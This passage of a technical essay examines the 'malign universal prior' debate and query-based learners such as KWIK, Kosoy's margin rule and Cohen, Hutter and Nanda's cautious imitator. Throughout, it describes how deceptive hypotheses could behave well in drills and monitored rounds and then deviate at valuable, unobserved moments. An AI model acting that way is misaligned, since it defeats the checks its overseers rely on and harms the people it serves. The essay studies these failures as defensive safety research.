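If the truth is in the class, the loss $D$ can cause is limited to little more than its initial lead, so it matters how large a lead the simplicity prior would give it. Christiano argued in 2016 that the lead might be substantial, and Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. The argument relies on the idea that the shortest program for a task may do it in a roundabout way. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to write ordinary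 Python as text and pass it to the command that executes text as code. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate some simple universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

An honest program must describe the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the learner's data come from, which may take many bits. Agents in a simulated universe could work out where someone is using a simplicity prior to make important decisions, and make predictions only for those places. Xu guesses that this concentrates their predictive power by a factor of a million to a billion. Xu also argues that a program that is honest for a while and then deviates doesn't need extra length for the plan to deviate, because the program only describes the universe and the agents come up with the plan.

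The blogger nostalgebraist objects, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), that agents inside a computable universe cannot compute the prior they are supposed to manipulate, or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using a practical substitute, but that substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a universe until life evolves is very slow. So the agents could influence only a prior that nobody uses. A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will choose among them without simulating it. That is plausible for crude influence, but the agents must first predict someone's data accurately for a long time, which is much harder than guessing how a government will choose.

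In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025), previously a sceptic, partly accepts the argument. Wyeth points out that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer. Under the prior, the data could come from inside a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. Agents who simulate only decision makers get most of this information without those extra bits. Wyeth still lists many conditions these agents must meet. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and they must have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with other such civilizations. Finally, they must intervene at a particular moment, which takes bits to describe. Moments with short descriptions become rare, so the learner should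 eventually conclude that no intervention is coming, though perhaps only after many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

Other writers have argued that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, expects it in any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, illustrates it with a story about a truthful oracle. Humans in a dispute with aliens ask the oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war or of having given in. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a pivotal moment take few resources and probably outnumber the real one, and that whoever runs them will make their preferred answer come true. It therefore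 predicts what the simulators want. Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for probabilities. They should have weighted each possibility by how much depended on it, because a choice made inside a small simulation affects very little. Matolcsi also doubts that the argument will have practical consequences any time soon.

The initial lead is therefore speculative, and the hypothesis class of a learner with limited computing power may not include the truth. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and relied on its error bound for safety. Another replied that deceptive programs could stay well within the bound and time their errors, and offered perhaps \$400 for an explanation of how the bound rules them out. The bound does not rule them out, because it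 compares the learner with the best *efficient* program, and a time limit will usually exclude a full simulation of our universe. The benchmark is then weaker than the truth, as in Christiano's example, and a deceptive program can regain the weight it loses through its errors by predicting better than the benchmark on other questions.

### Whether enough data removes the influence

John Wentworth made a more general objection in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents in the prior who distort their predictions to gain influence must therefore eventually lose that influence, so the learner's owner could train it long enough for this to happen before asking it anything important. Wentworth made an exception for worlds that react to the predictor's outputs. Such a world contains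 an uncomputable predictor, so the world isn't computable either, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

This is true in the limit. If a hypothesis agrees with the truth for a while and then deviates, it does so at some finite time. Since the prior weights add up to one, the total prior weight of such hypotheses that have not yet deviated after $N$ rounds shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Under the simplicity prior it shrinks extraordinarily slowly, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. "Deviate on night $10^{100}$" is hardly longer than "deviate on night 1,000". Wentworth acknowledges that nobody can compute how much data would be enough. A hypothesis that deviates at the first valuable shipment doesn't have to specify a date, so "enough data" would have to include a valuable shipment.

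The exception for reactive worlds also matters. If the guard reads the forecast and takes whichever action has the higher forecast probability, a forecast of an open gate comes true, and $D$ can bring about the theft without losing any bits. Kusum's theorem extends the error bound to worlds that contain the predictor, but that doesn't help the owner here because the harmful forecast is accurate.

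Christiano replied to Wentworth that the agents don't need a reactive world. If some important decisions bring no feedback, and the agents can recognize which ones, they can deviate only on those. He suspected that a reflective oracle would leave this problem unchanged. He was right, because hypotheses still lose no weight for unobserved errors, and Kusum's bound counts losses only on symbols the learner observes.

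The owner can make those decisions harder to recognize. Suppose that after each forecast the owner checks the gate with probability 1/20, using a draw that no hypothesis can predict, and the learner updates only on checked nights. If the truth is deterministic and has prior weight $2^{-30}$, at most 30 majority errors can occur on checked nights. Each error has a 1/20 chance of occurring on a checked night, so the expected number of errors over all nights is at most 600, compared with at most 30 if the owner checked every night.

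Random checks work only for questions that someone can answer. *Online guarantees and AI control* warned against training a predictor on questions whose answers people know and then relying on it for questions whose answers they don't. The predictor may have learned to give the answer that people would give, and no test could reveal this if no obtainable data could distinguish that answer from the correct one.

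The second condition in Christiano's reply was that there must be time to recover after the feedback arrives, which a catastrophe does not allow. Wentworth didn't think catastrophes were central, because the feedback can come in advance. The owner could stage shipments with empty crates and train the learner on those. This works against a $D$ that can't tell a drill from a real shipment, because it loses ten bits each time it deviates in a drill, but a $D$ that can tell the difference behaves well in every drill and keeps its weight. A later reply in the same thread made the general point that someone has to find the inputs that trigger the deviation before they come up in real use.

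Christiano agreed with Wentworth that the malignness of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argued that a learner that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power poorly, and that one should avoid that situation for other reasons too. But the warehouse problem requires only a hypothesis that treats real shipments differently, which need not be smarter than the learner. When the first real shipment arrives, $T$ and $D$ give opposite predictions, and a learner that has kept both can detect the disagreement before it acts.

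## Learners that answer only when the remaining hypotheses agree

The simplest way to use such a disagreement is to keep every hypothesis that the data have not contradicted, answer when they all give the same answer, and otherwise query (ask the human). If the truth is in the class and all the hypotheses are deterministic, this learner makes no errors. But with $N$ equally weighted hypotheses it may need $N-1$ queries, whereas a mixture makes at most $\log_2 N$ errors. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that needs far fewer queries if the deceptive hypotheses don't have much more prior weight than the truth.

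### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined this kind of learning, called KWIK, for agents whose choices determine what they observe. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes, whose costs depend on unknown weights. It takes the middle route, incurs a cost of 13, and finds weights that fit everything it has seen. These weights put both other routes at 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never finds out that the top one costs only 12. A learner that checked whether its data determine the cost of the top route would find that they don't, and could then try that route.

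In the formal definition, the environment picks a true function from a class that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time. It may choose the function and the inputs adversarially. For each input, the learner gives an output or replies "I don't know". With probability at least $1-\beta$, all of the learner's outputs must be within $\alpha$ of the correct ones. The number of "I don't know" replies must have a bound that depends only on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the class. The learner sees the correct output, or a noisy observation of it, only after such a reply.

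The better-known PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework also requires accurate answers, but only after a training period and only on inputs from a fixed distribution. This gives little protection against a hypothesis that predicts well until the first valuable shipment. KWIK learning, like the error bounds for mixtures, allows any sequence of inputs.

### At most one query per false hypothesis

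For a finite class of deterministic hypotheses, Li and colleagues use the unanimity rule described above, which they call the enumeration algorithm. The true hypothesis never contradicts the data, so the learner never removes it. When all remaining hypotheses agree, their shared answer is therefore correct. When they disagree, the learner queries the human, whose answer contradicts at least one of them, so each query removes at least one hypothesis. Since the learner starts with $N$ hypotheses and always keeps the true one, it makes at most $N-1$ queries.

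In the warehouse, a learner with only the two deterministic hypotheses would answer "locks" on the first three nights and ask the guard on the fourth. It would need no feedback on its answers, because it answers only when every remaining hypothesis agrees, and checking such an answer could not remove a false hypothesis. Unobserved decisions left a gap in the bounds for mixtures, but they leave none here, because a remaining hypothesis cannot deviate from the truth without causing a query.

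The rule can also require few queries. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two patrons are. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups, but only $20 \times 19 = 380$ hypotheses, so 379 queries are enough.

The proof does not use prior weights. A hypothesis with a billionth of the truth's weight can trigger a query as easily as one with a thousand times the truth's weight. The simplicity prior gives some weight to infinitely many programs, so the rule needs a cutoff. If the owner knows that the truth has prior weight at least $\delta$, the learner can discard every hypothesis with less. At most $1/\delta$ hypotheses remain, and the bound becomes $1/\delta - 1$ queries.

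### Christiano's example

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a bad case for these learners. There are $N$ hypotheses about a human, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, every hypothesis except one false one predicts the right action.

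A warehouse version has $N$ deliveries, and the guard would refuse only the one in which thieves are hiding. Hypothesis $i$ is that the guard would refuse delivery $i$ and accept the rest. At every delivery, one hypothesis predicts refusal and all the others predict acceptance. The hypothesis that predicts refusal is wrong except at the delivery with the thieves, and the pattern of predictions does not distinguish that delivery from the others.

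A learner that must not let the thieves in therefore has to ask about each delivery until the guard refuses one. Christiano concluded that it must query on all $N$ decisions. Strictly, $N-1$ queries are enough, because if the guard accepts the first $N-1$ deliveries, only one hypothesis is left. Michael Cohen similarly replied that the earlier queries will have ruled out some of the false hypotheses, but he accepted Christiano's conclusion. Taking a moderate risk doesn't save many queries. If the thieves are equally likely to be in any delivery, a learner that asks about half of them and accepts the others has an even chance of letting the thieves in.

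With equal prior weights, $w = 1/N$, so avoiding the error takes about $1/w$ queries. The mixture's majority prediction accepts one delivery after another and makes a single error, on the delivery with the thieves, which is well within its limit of $\log_2(1/w)$. For $w = 2^{-30}$, the cautious learner may have to make more than a billion queries, which would take 34 years at one per second. Christiano thought that a correct model of a human probably had a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

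*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) already used this class of hypotheses, in the form of functions that are positive on exactly one of $2^n$ inputs. A learner that always guesses "negative" makes one mistake and then knows the function, while a learner that is not allowed any mistakes can need $2^n - 1$ queries. The paper also shows that $N-1$ queries are unavoidable for $N$ hypotheses if, whenever two or more remain, some input separates exactly one of them from the rest. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may name several possible labels at once, but it errs if it includes one that the true hypothesis forbids or omits the label that occurs. The worst-case number of mistakes for $N$ hypotheses can then also be $N-1$.

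### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a middle way between asking about everything and never asking. Their learner may make up to $k$ mistakes and sees the right answer every round. For $k=1$ it counts the hypotheses on each side. If the smaller side has fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ members, the learner follows the larger side, and otherwise it queries. Before the first mistake, each query removes at least $\sqrt N$ hypotheses, so there can be at most $\sqrt N$ queries. A mistake leaves fewer than $\sqrt N$ hypotheses, and the unanimity rule can finish the job with fewer than $\sqrt N$ further queries. For general $k$, the limit is $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$. With $N = 2^{30}$ it falls quickly:

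| Mistakes allowed | Queries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 1 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 320 |
| 9 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 |

Permitting a single mistake reduces the number of queries by a factor of more than 16,000. This reduction is worthless in Christiano's example, because only one hypothesis disagrees with the others about the delivery with the thieves, so the learner disregards it and makes its one mistake there. Permitting a mistake to save queries is worthwhile when mistakes are only a bit worse than queries, but not when an adversary chooses when the mistake happens.

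Later work studied the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions in a related problem, where an adversary inserts its own inputs into an otherwise random stream and the learner may abstain on those inputs without penalty. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that limiting mistakes to the order of $T^a$ in $T$ rounds requires on the order of $dT^{1-a}$ needless abstentions, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. This result applies when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance and the learner doesn't know the distribution of the random inputs.

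### Kosoy's margin rule

Christiano wanted a bound that used how unusual the false hypotheses in his example are. Most wrong models of a guard do not make errors aimed at letting thieves in, and perhaps the few that do have little combined weight. Kosoy replied with a rule that needs a lower bound $\delta$ on the prior weight of the truth and an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the total prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses.

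There are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. The learner first discards all hypotheses with prior weight below $\delta$. In each round it adds up the prior weights of the uncontradicted hypotheses that predict 0, which gives $p_0$, and of those that predict 1, which gives $p_1$. It doesn't rescale these sums, so they shrink as hypotheses drop out. Then:

- If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_1 = 0$, it answers 0.
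- If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_0 = 0$, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it queries.

Suppose 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$. Deleting every deceptive hypothesis would lower $p_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and could not raise $p_1$, so 0 would still be ahead. The learner therefore gives the same answer it would have given with no deceptive hypotheses in its prior. That answer may still be wrong, because non-deceptive but mistaken hypotheses can together outweigh the true one.

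This run uses $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The guard always locks the gate, and the learner gets feedback only when it asks.

| Shipment | Weight on "locks" | Weight on "leaves open" | The learner | Weight left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | answers "locks" | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | queries | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | queries | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | queries | 0.12 |
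| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | queries | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0 | answers "locks" | 0.07 |

At the fourth shipment, a majority vote would have left the gate open. But the lead of 0.06 could have come entirely from deceptive hypotheses, so the learner asked instead of answering.

To bound the number of queries, let $S = p_0 + p_1$ be the weight left before a query. The two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the larger one weighs at most $(S+\varepsilon)/2$. The human's answer removes one side. If $S'$ is the weight of the other, then

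$$S' \le \frac{S+\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S' - \varepsilon \le \frac{S-\varepsilon}{2}$$

Each query at least halves the excess over $\varepsilon$. The excess starts below 1, so after $\log_2(1/\delta)$ queries, rounded up, it is at most $\delta$. The remaining hypotheses then weigh at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ together and at least $\delta$ each, which means that there are at most $\varepsilon/\delta + 1$ of them. From here on, each query still removes at least one, and the truth always stays. The total is at most

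$$\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} = \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log_2\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

When $\varepsilon/\delta$ is large, its logarithm is small beside it, which leaves Kosoy's estimate of roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$.

The limit on queries depends mostly on the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. With $\delta = 2^{-30}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, the limit is $30 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}054$ queries, compared with more than a billion for the unanimity rule. Dividing both weights by $2^{1000}$ would add only 1,000 queries, but raising $\varepsilon$ to $2^{-10}$ while keeping $\delta$ at $2^{-30}$ would push the limit above a million.

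Once the remaining weight has fallen to $\varepsilon$, no side can lead by more than $\varepsilon$, so the margin rule becomes the unanimity rule. In Christiano's example this holds from the start, because the false hypotheses have nearly all the weight and $\varepsilon/\delta = N-1$. A smaller copy of the example shows that the term $\varepsilon/\delta$ is necessary. If early data have removed all the honest but mistaken hypotheses, and 1,024 deceptive ones remain, each with the same weight as the truth, they can still reproduce the deliveries problem and force 1,024 queries. Christiano agreed that the rule settled the question of how many queries are needed for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans.

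### What the rule takes for granted

The owner has to know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Kosoy conceded that they are hard to determine, but expected any alignment method to have parameters of this sort. Setting $\varepsilon$ too high or $\delta$ too low preserves the protection and only adds queries. But if $\varepsilon$ is too low, deceptive hypotheses can decide a vote by themselves. If $\delta$ is too high, the learner may discard the truth at the start, and the remaining hypotheses can then all agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also left open the problem of KWIK learning when the hypothesis class does not contain the truth.

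Kosoy also assumed that a predictor is safe if its prior contains no deceptive hypotheses, which she found plausible but wanted to justify formally. In an earlier comment, she had considered a similar assumption, that it is safe to follow any non-deceptive hypothesis at any given time. She called it cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, in one model the guard might leave the gate open but switch on the alarm, and in another the guard might lock the gate but leave the alarm off. Following either model alone is fine, but a learner that follows the first about the gate and the second about the alarm leaves the warehouse open with no alarm. In that comment, she suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator. She also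 worried that a deceptive hypothesis might exploit the physical difference between an action taken by the AI and the same action taken by the user.

Replacing a safe answer with a query must also never create a danger, an assumption that Kosoy said "can and should be questioned". A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, can't wait for its owner to reply. Christiano worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organize the rest. A learner must also run the hypotheses it compares, and Christiano estimated that this could make each prediction take about $\varepsilon/\delta$ times as much computation as running only one.

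Finally, the proof needs deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy thought that dropping this condition was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible if each of them is 0 or 1. Randomness also makes learning slower. Li and colleagues need $\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$ queries to learn the bias of a single coin to within $\alpha$, with a risk of failure $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5%, that is 185 tosses for a tolerance of 0.1 and 18,445 for a tolerance of 0.01. A deceptive hypothesis could exploit this by shifting the human's probabilities only slightly. Christiano conjectured that the number of queries would then be on the order of $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, which turns the 1,024 in the earlier example into about a million.

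## The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

A learner that imitates someone who acts partly at random can rarely rule out a hypothesis for good, because such a person may occasionally do almost anything. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for this case that acts only to the extent that its leading models of the demonstrator all agree, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. Cohen's announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the result as a bound on what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. The theorems give such a bound if the true policy is in the learner's model class, but the constants are so large that the bound rules out almost nothing over any practical length of time.

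### The algorithm

The imitator starts with a finite or countable class of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a positive prior weight. A policy may depend on the whole history, and the environment may be anything at all, because the imitator never has to predict it. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It computes posterior weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. Its own past actions are no evidence about the demonstrator.
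2. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and forms a top set. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability it queries, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

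In symbols, if $S$ is the top set, the imitator itself takes action $a$ with probability $m(a)$ and queries with probability $\theta$, where

$$m(a) = \min_{\pi \in S} \pi(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a m(a)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how cautious the learner is. Every policy with posterior weight above $\alpha$ is in the top set, which never has more than $1/\alpha$ members. A smaller $\alpha$ adds more policies to the set, and each addition can only lower the minimum probabilities and make queries more likely.

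### What a deceptive model can do

Suppose the warehouse guard has become slightly careless and leaves the gate open on 1% of nights. The true model $T$ gives exactly this probability. The deceptive model $D$ agrees with it on ordinary nights, but when a valuable shipment is in the yard, $D$ gives "leaves open" a probability of 60%. With both models in the top set, a shipment night looks like this:

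| | $T$ | $D$ | Imitator's own choice | Total, including queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.9841 |
| Leaves open | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0159 |
| Query | – | – | 0.59 | – |

The imitator leaves the gate open by its own choice with a probability of 1%, because the minimum can't exceed the probability under $T$. It asks the guard with a probability of 59%, and the guard leaves the gate open one time in a hundred, which adds 0.59 percentage points and brings the total to 1.59%. A mixture with equal weights would leave the gate open with a probability of 30.5%. If $D$ had a thousand times the weight of $T$, the mixture's probability would rise to almost 60%, while the imitator's would stay at 1.59% as long as $\alpha$ was below about 1/1,000.

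So $D$ can make the imitator less likely to take an action itself, but never more likely. The total probability of an open gate can rise only through queries, because the guard may leave the gate open when queried. In general, while the truth is in the top set, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability of taking it. $D$ also loses weight through the queries, about 1.3 bits relative to $T$ each time the guard answers by locking the gate. If $D$ instead gave "leaves open" a probability of 2%, it would lose much less, but it would raise the total probability of an open gate only from 1% to 1.01%.

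All of this depends on $T$ being in the top set. If $T$ dropped out and only $D$ remained, the imitator would follow $D$ and open the gate with probability 60%, without asking anyone.

### The theorems

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. One constant appears in most of the results:

$$s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

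**Limited querying (Theorem 1).** If $\theta_t$ is the query probability at step $t$, then

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3 \le s$$

The other results would be trivial without this one, since an imitator that always asked would match the demonstrator perfectly. The sum of the cubed query probabilities can be finite only if the query probability tends to zero, but it can fall slowly. If it fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing. In general, the theorem allows up to $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$ expected queries in $t$ steps.

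**Truth in the top set (Theorem 2).** The true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier result that $D$ rarely gets far ahead of $T$ by luck. The reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and its expected value never rises, so it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/w$. With $w = 2^{-30}$ and $\alpha = 2^{-40}$, the true policy has at most a one in 1,024 chance of ever leaving the set. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the true policy never loses weight, so any $\alpha$ below $w$ guarantees that it stays in the set.

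**Convergence (Theorem 3).** While the truth is in the top set, each of the imitator's own action probabilities is at most the demonstrator's, and the shortfalls add up to exactly $\theta$. Theorem 1 therefore also bounds the distance between the two policies. Given that the truth never leaves the top set, the expected sum of the cubed distances is at most $s/(1-\alpha/w)$.

**KL bound (Theorem 4).** Small differences between policies could still lead to very different events, so this theorem compares whole histories of actions and observations. Over the first $t$ steps, again given that the truth stays in the top set, the KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's is at most

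$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2} - \ln\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right)$$

Each step adds at most $\theta$ to the divergence, which produces the $t^{2/3}$ in the bound. The total may grow without limit, but the average per step tends to zero. For a mixture updated on every outcome, the total is at most $\ln(1/w)$. This direction of the divergence heavily penalizes events that the imitator would cause and the demonstrator would not. The imitator may still fail to do some things that the demonstrator would do.

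**Preserved unlikeliness (Theorem 5).** Take any bad event within the first $t$ steps, and let $b$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let $p$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set. The proof establishes that

$$p\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s\,t^2}{p}\right)^{1/3}\right) \le b$$

and solves this for $p$. As $b$ goes to zero, so does $p$, though only about as fast as one over the cube of $\ln(1/b)$.

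Cohen and colleagues wanted a result of this kind because earlier guarantees for imitators assume that losses have a fixed maximum. People keep devastating events very unlikely, so an event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than one whose probability rises from 1% to 2%. Under a guarantee that only limits the average of a bounded loss, the two changes would count as about equally bad.

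The guarantee is exact when $b$ is zero: while the truth is in the top set, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do. For other events the guarantee is weak. With two equally likely models, two actions and $\alpha = 1/20$, $s$ is 960,000, and the theorem requires $b$ to be below roughly $10^{-19{,}900}$ to keep $p$ below 1% for 1,000 steps. A much cruder argument shows that a $b$ of about $10^{-303}$ is enough, because the factor $1+\theta$ is never more than 2 and so the imitator can multiply the probability of an event by at most $2^{1000}$. Theorem 5 improves on this argument only after about $3s/p$ steps, or 290 million in this example.

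The proof gives such a loose bound because Theorem 1 limits the number of queries only on average. An unlikely event could coincide with the imitator querying far more than usual, and each query gives the event another chance to happen.

The truth may also leave the top set at some point, with probability at most $\alpha/w$, and none of these limits apply after that. An owner who can accept only a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe therefore needs an $\alpha$ a million times smaller than $w$. Every tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ multiplies $s$ by a thousand.

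### Why the top models converge

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with ordinary sequence prediction, in which the learner sees every outcome. The learner predicts with a mixture of only the $n$ hypotheses with the highest posterior weight. For $n = 1$ this is MAP prediction. Cohen and colleagues extend Poland and Hutter's method for that case to show that the mixture's expected total squared error is at most $6/w + 3$ for every $n$. The bound contains $1/w$ instead of $\log(1/w)$ for the same reason as in MAP prediction.

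The imitator needs every hypothesis in the top set to be accurate, not just their average. Suppose the tenth-ranked hypothesis has one tenth of the combined weight of the top ten. Then its prediction equals ten times that of the top-ten mixture minus nine times that of the top-nine mixture. If both mixtures are within 0.01 of the truth, the hypothesis must be within 0.19 of the truth. A hypothesis can have a large error inside an accurate mixture only if its share of the weight is tiny, and the top set excludes hypotheses with a share below $\alpha$.

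This step divides the error by $\alpha$, and squaring turns that into a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. Summing the errors of up to $1/\alpha$ members gives the third factor of $1/\alpha$. If every member converges to the truth, so do the minimum probabilities, and the leftover probability $\theta$ shrinks to zero. If the learner saw every outcome, the sum of $\theta^2$ would have the limit $s$.

But the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it queries, which happens with probability $\theta$. A disagreement of size $\theta^2$ therefore counts towards the limit only a fraction $\theta$ of the time, so it contributes $\theta^3$ on average.

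### A travel agent with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagram-friendly look. The agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each combination of client and feature, so the 12 combinations give $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models of the agent.

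A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without one.

With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator made 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, with a spread of about 53 over 20 random seeds. No client quit. In most steps, no client made a request and every model agreed on doing nothing. Clients made requests in about 12,300 steps, so the imitator made a query for roughly 4% of requests.

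For one client at step 1,000, the probability of one recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the models in the top set. The imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11, although the model that the data favoured gave 0.22. Models about 20 bits behind the favoured one still affected the imitator's probabilities, because an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ keeps a model in the set until it is about 46 bits behind.

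These numbers can be put into Theorem 1. There are 17 possible actions, the 16 recommendations and doing nothing. If the prior is uniform, $1/w$ is 531,441 and

$$s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}$$

The sum of cubed query probabilities cannot exceed the number of steps, so the theorem's limit on that sum has no effect in a run of 32,768 steps. It would begin to restrict the queries only after about $10^{50}$ steps. The imitator learned far faster than the theorem guarantees. However, no model in this experiment waits for an opportunity to deviate. Each model uses the same probabilities throughout, so a wrong one becomes apparent after its client makes a few requests. The experiment therefore shows that the method can be efficient when wrong models are not deceptive, but it doesn't test how the method would perform against deceptive ones.

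### The price of a small prior weight

The limit in Theorem 1 is proportional to $1/(\alpha^3 w)$, and $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$ for the other theorems to be useful, so the limit grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$ as $w$ shrinks. For $w = 2^{-30}$, $\alpha = 2^{-40}$ and two actions, the limit is about $7 \times 10^{46}$. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and say they don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

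They suggest softening it by having the demonstrator act alone for the first $N$ steps, then using the posterior weights as the new prior weights. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action at a given step, the weight of the truth roughly doubles, so even a short period could raise it a great deal. The gain is small if only one model fails at each step, and deceptive models can behave well throughout the period. There was later disagreement about how many queries deceptive models could then force.

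The owner must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. Cohen and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they give no general method for estimating $w$, which depends entirely on the prior. As with the threshold $\delta$ in Kosoy's margin rule, setting $\alpha$ too low only adds queries, but setting it too high may exclude the truth.

If the class doesn't contain the true policy, the theorems don't apply. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the best approximation in the class makes that event unlikely. The minimum rule gives some support for this. At any single step, one model in the top set that gives a dangerous action a low probability is enough to make the imitator unlikely to choose it, even if that model is wrong about everything else. But nobody has proved that such a model would stay in the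 set, and it might not, because an inaccurate model keeps losing weight.

### Fairness

Theorems 4 and 5 also need a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment must respond the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on who chose the earlier actions. Without fairness, perfect imitation of the actions would not lead to similar events. For example, if a client would cancel the contract on learning that software wrote the emails, perfect imitation of the demonstrator's emails would not prevent the cancellation.

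The condition is easy to violate in practice. A query takes time, and the delay can change the situation. Demonstrators change too. A guard who decides about the gate only twice a year may get out of practice, or may approve whatever the imitator seems to predict. Theorems 1 to 3 still hold, provided the class contains a policy that describes how the guard changes.

### Environments that restart

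Cohen and colleagues stress that their imitator's environment never resets. All the earlier theory they review divides experience into episodes of a fixed length, after which the environment returns to its starting conditions. Accurate simulation could provide such resets for some tasks, but not for their example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients might need.

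In the episodic setting, the simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions in the situations the expert encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in those situations can make as many as $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $H$ steps, because a single mistake may take it into a situation the expert never encountered. With 1,000 steps and one error in 100,000, that is up to 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.01 if errors did not lead to further errors.

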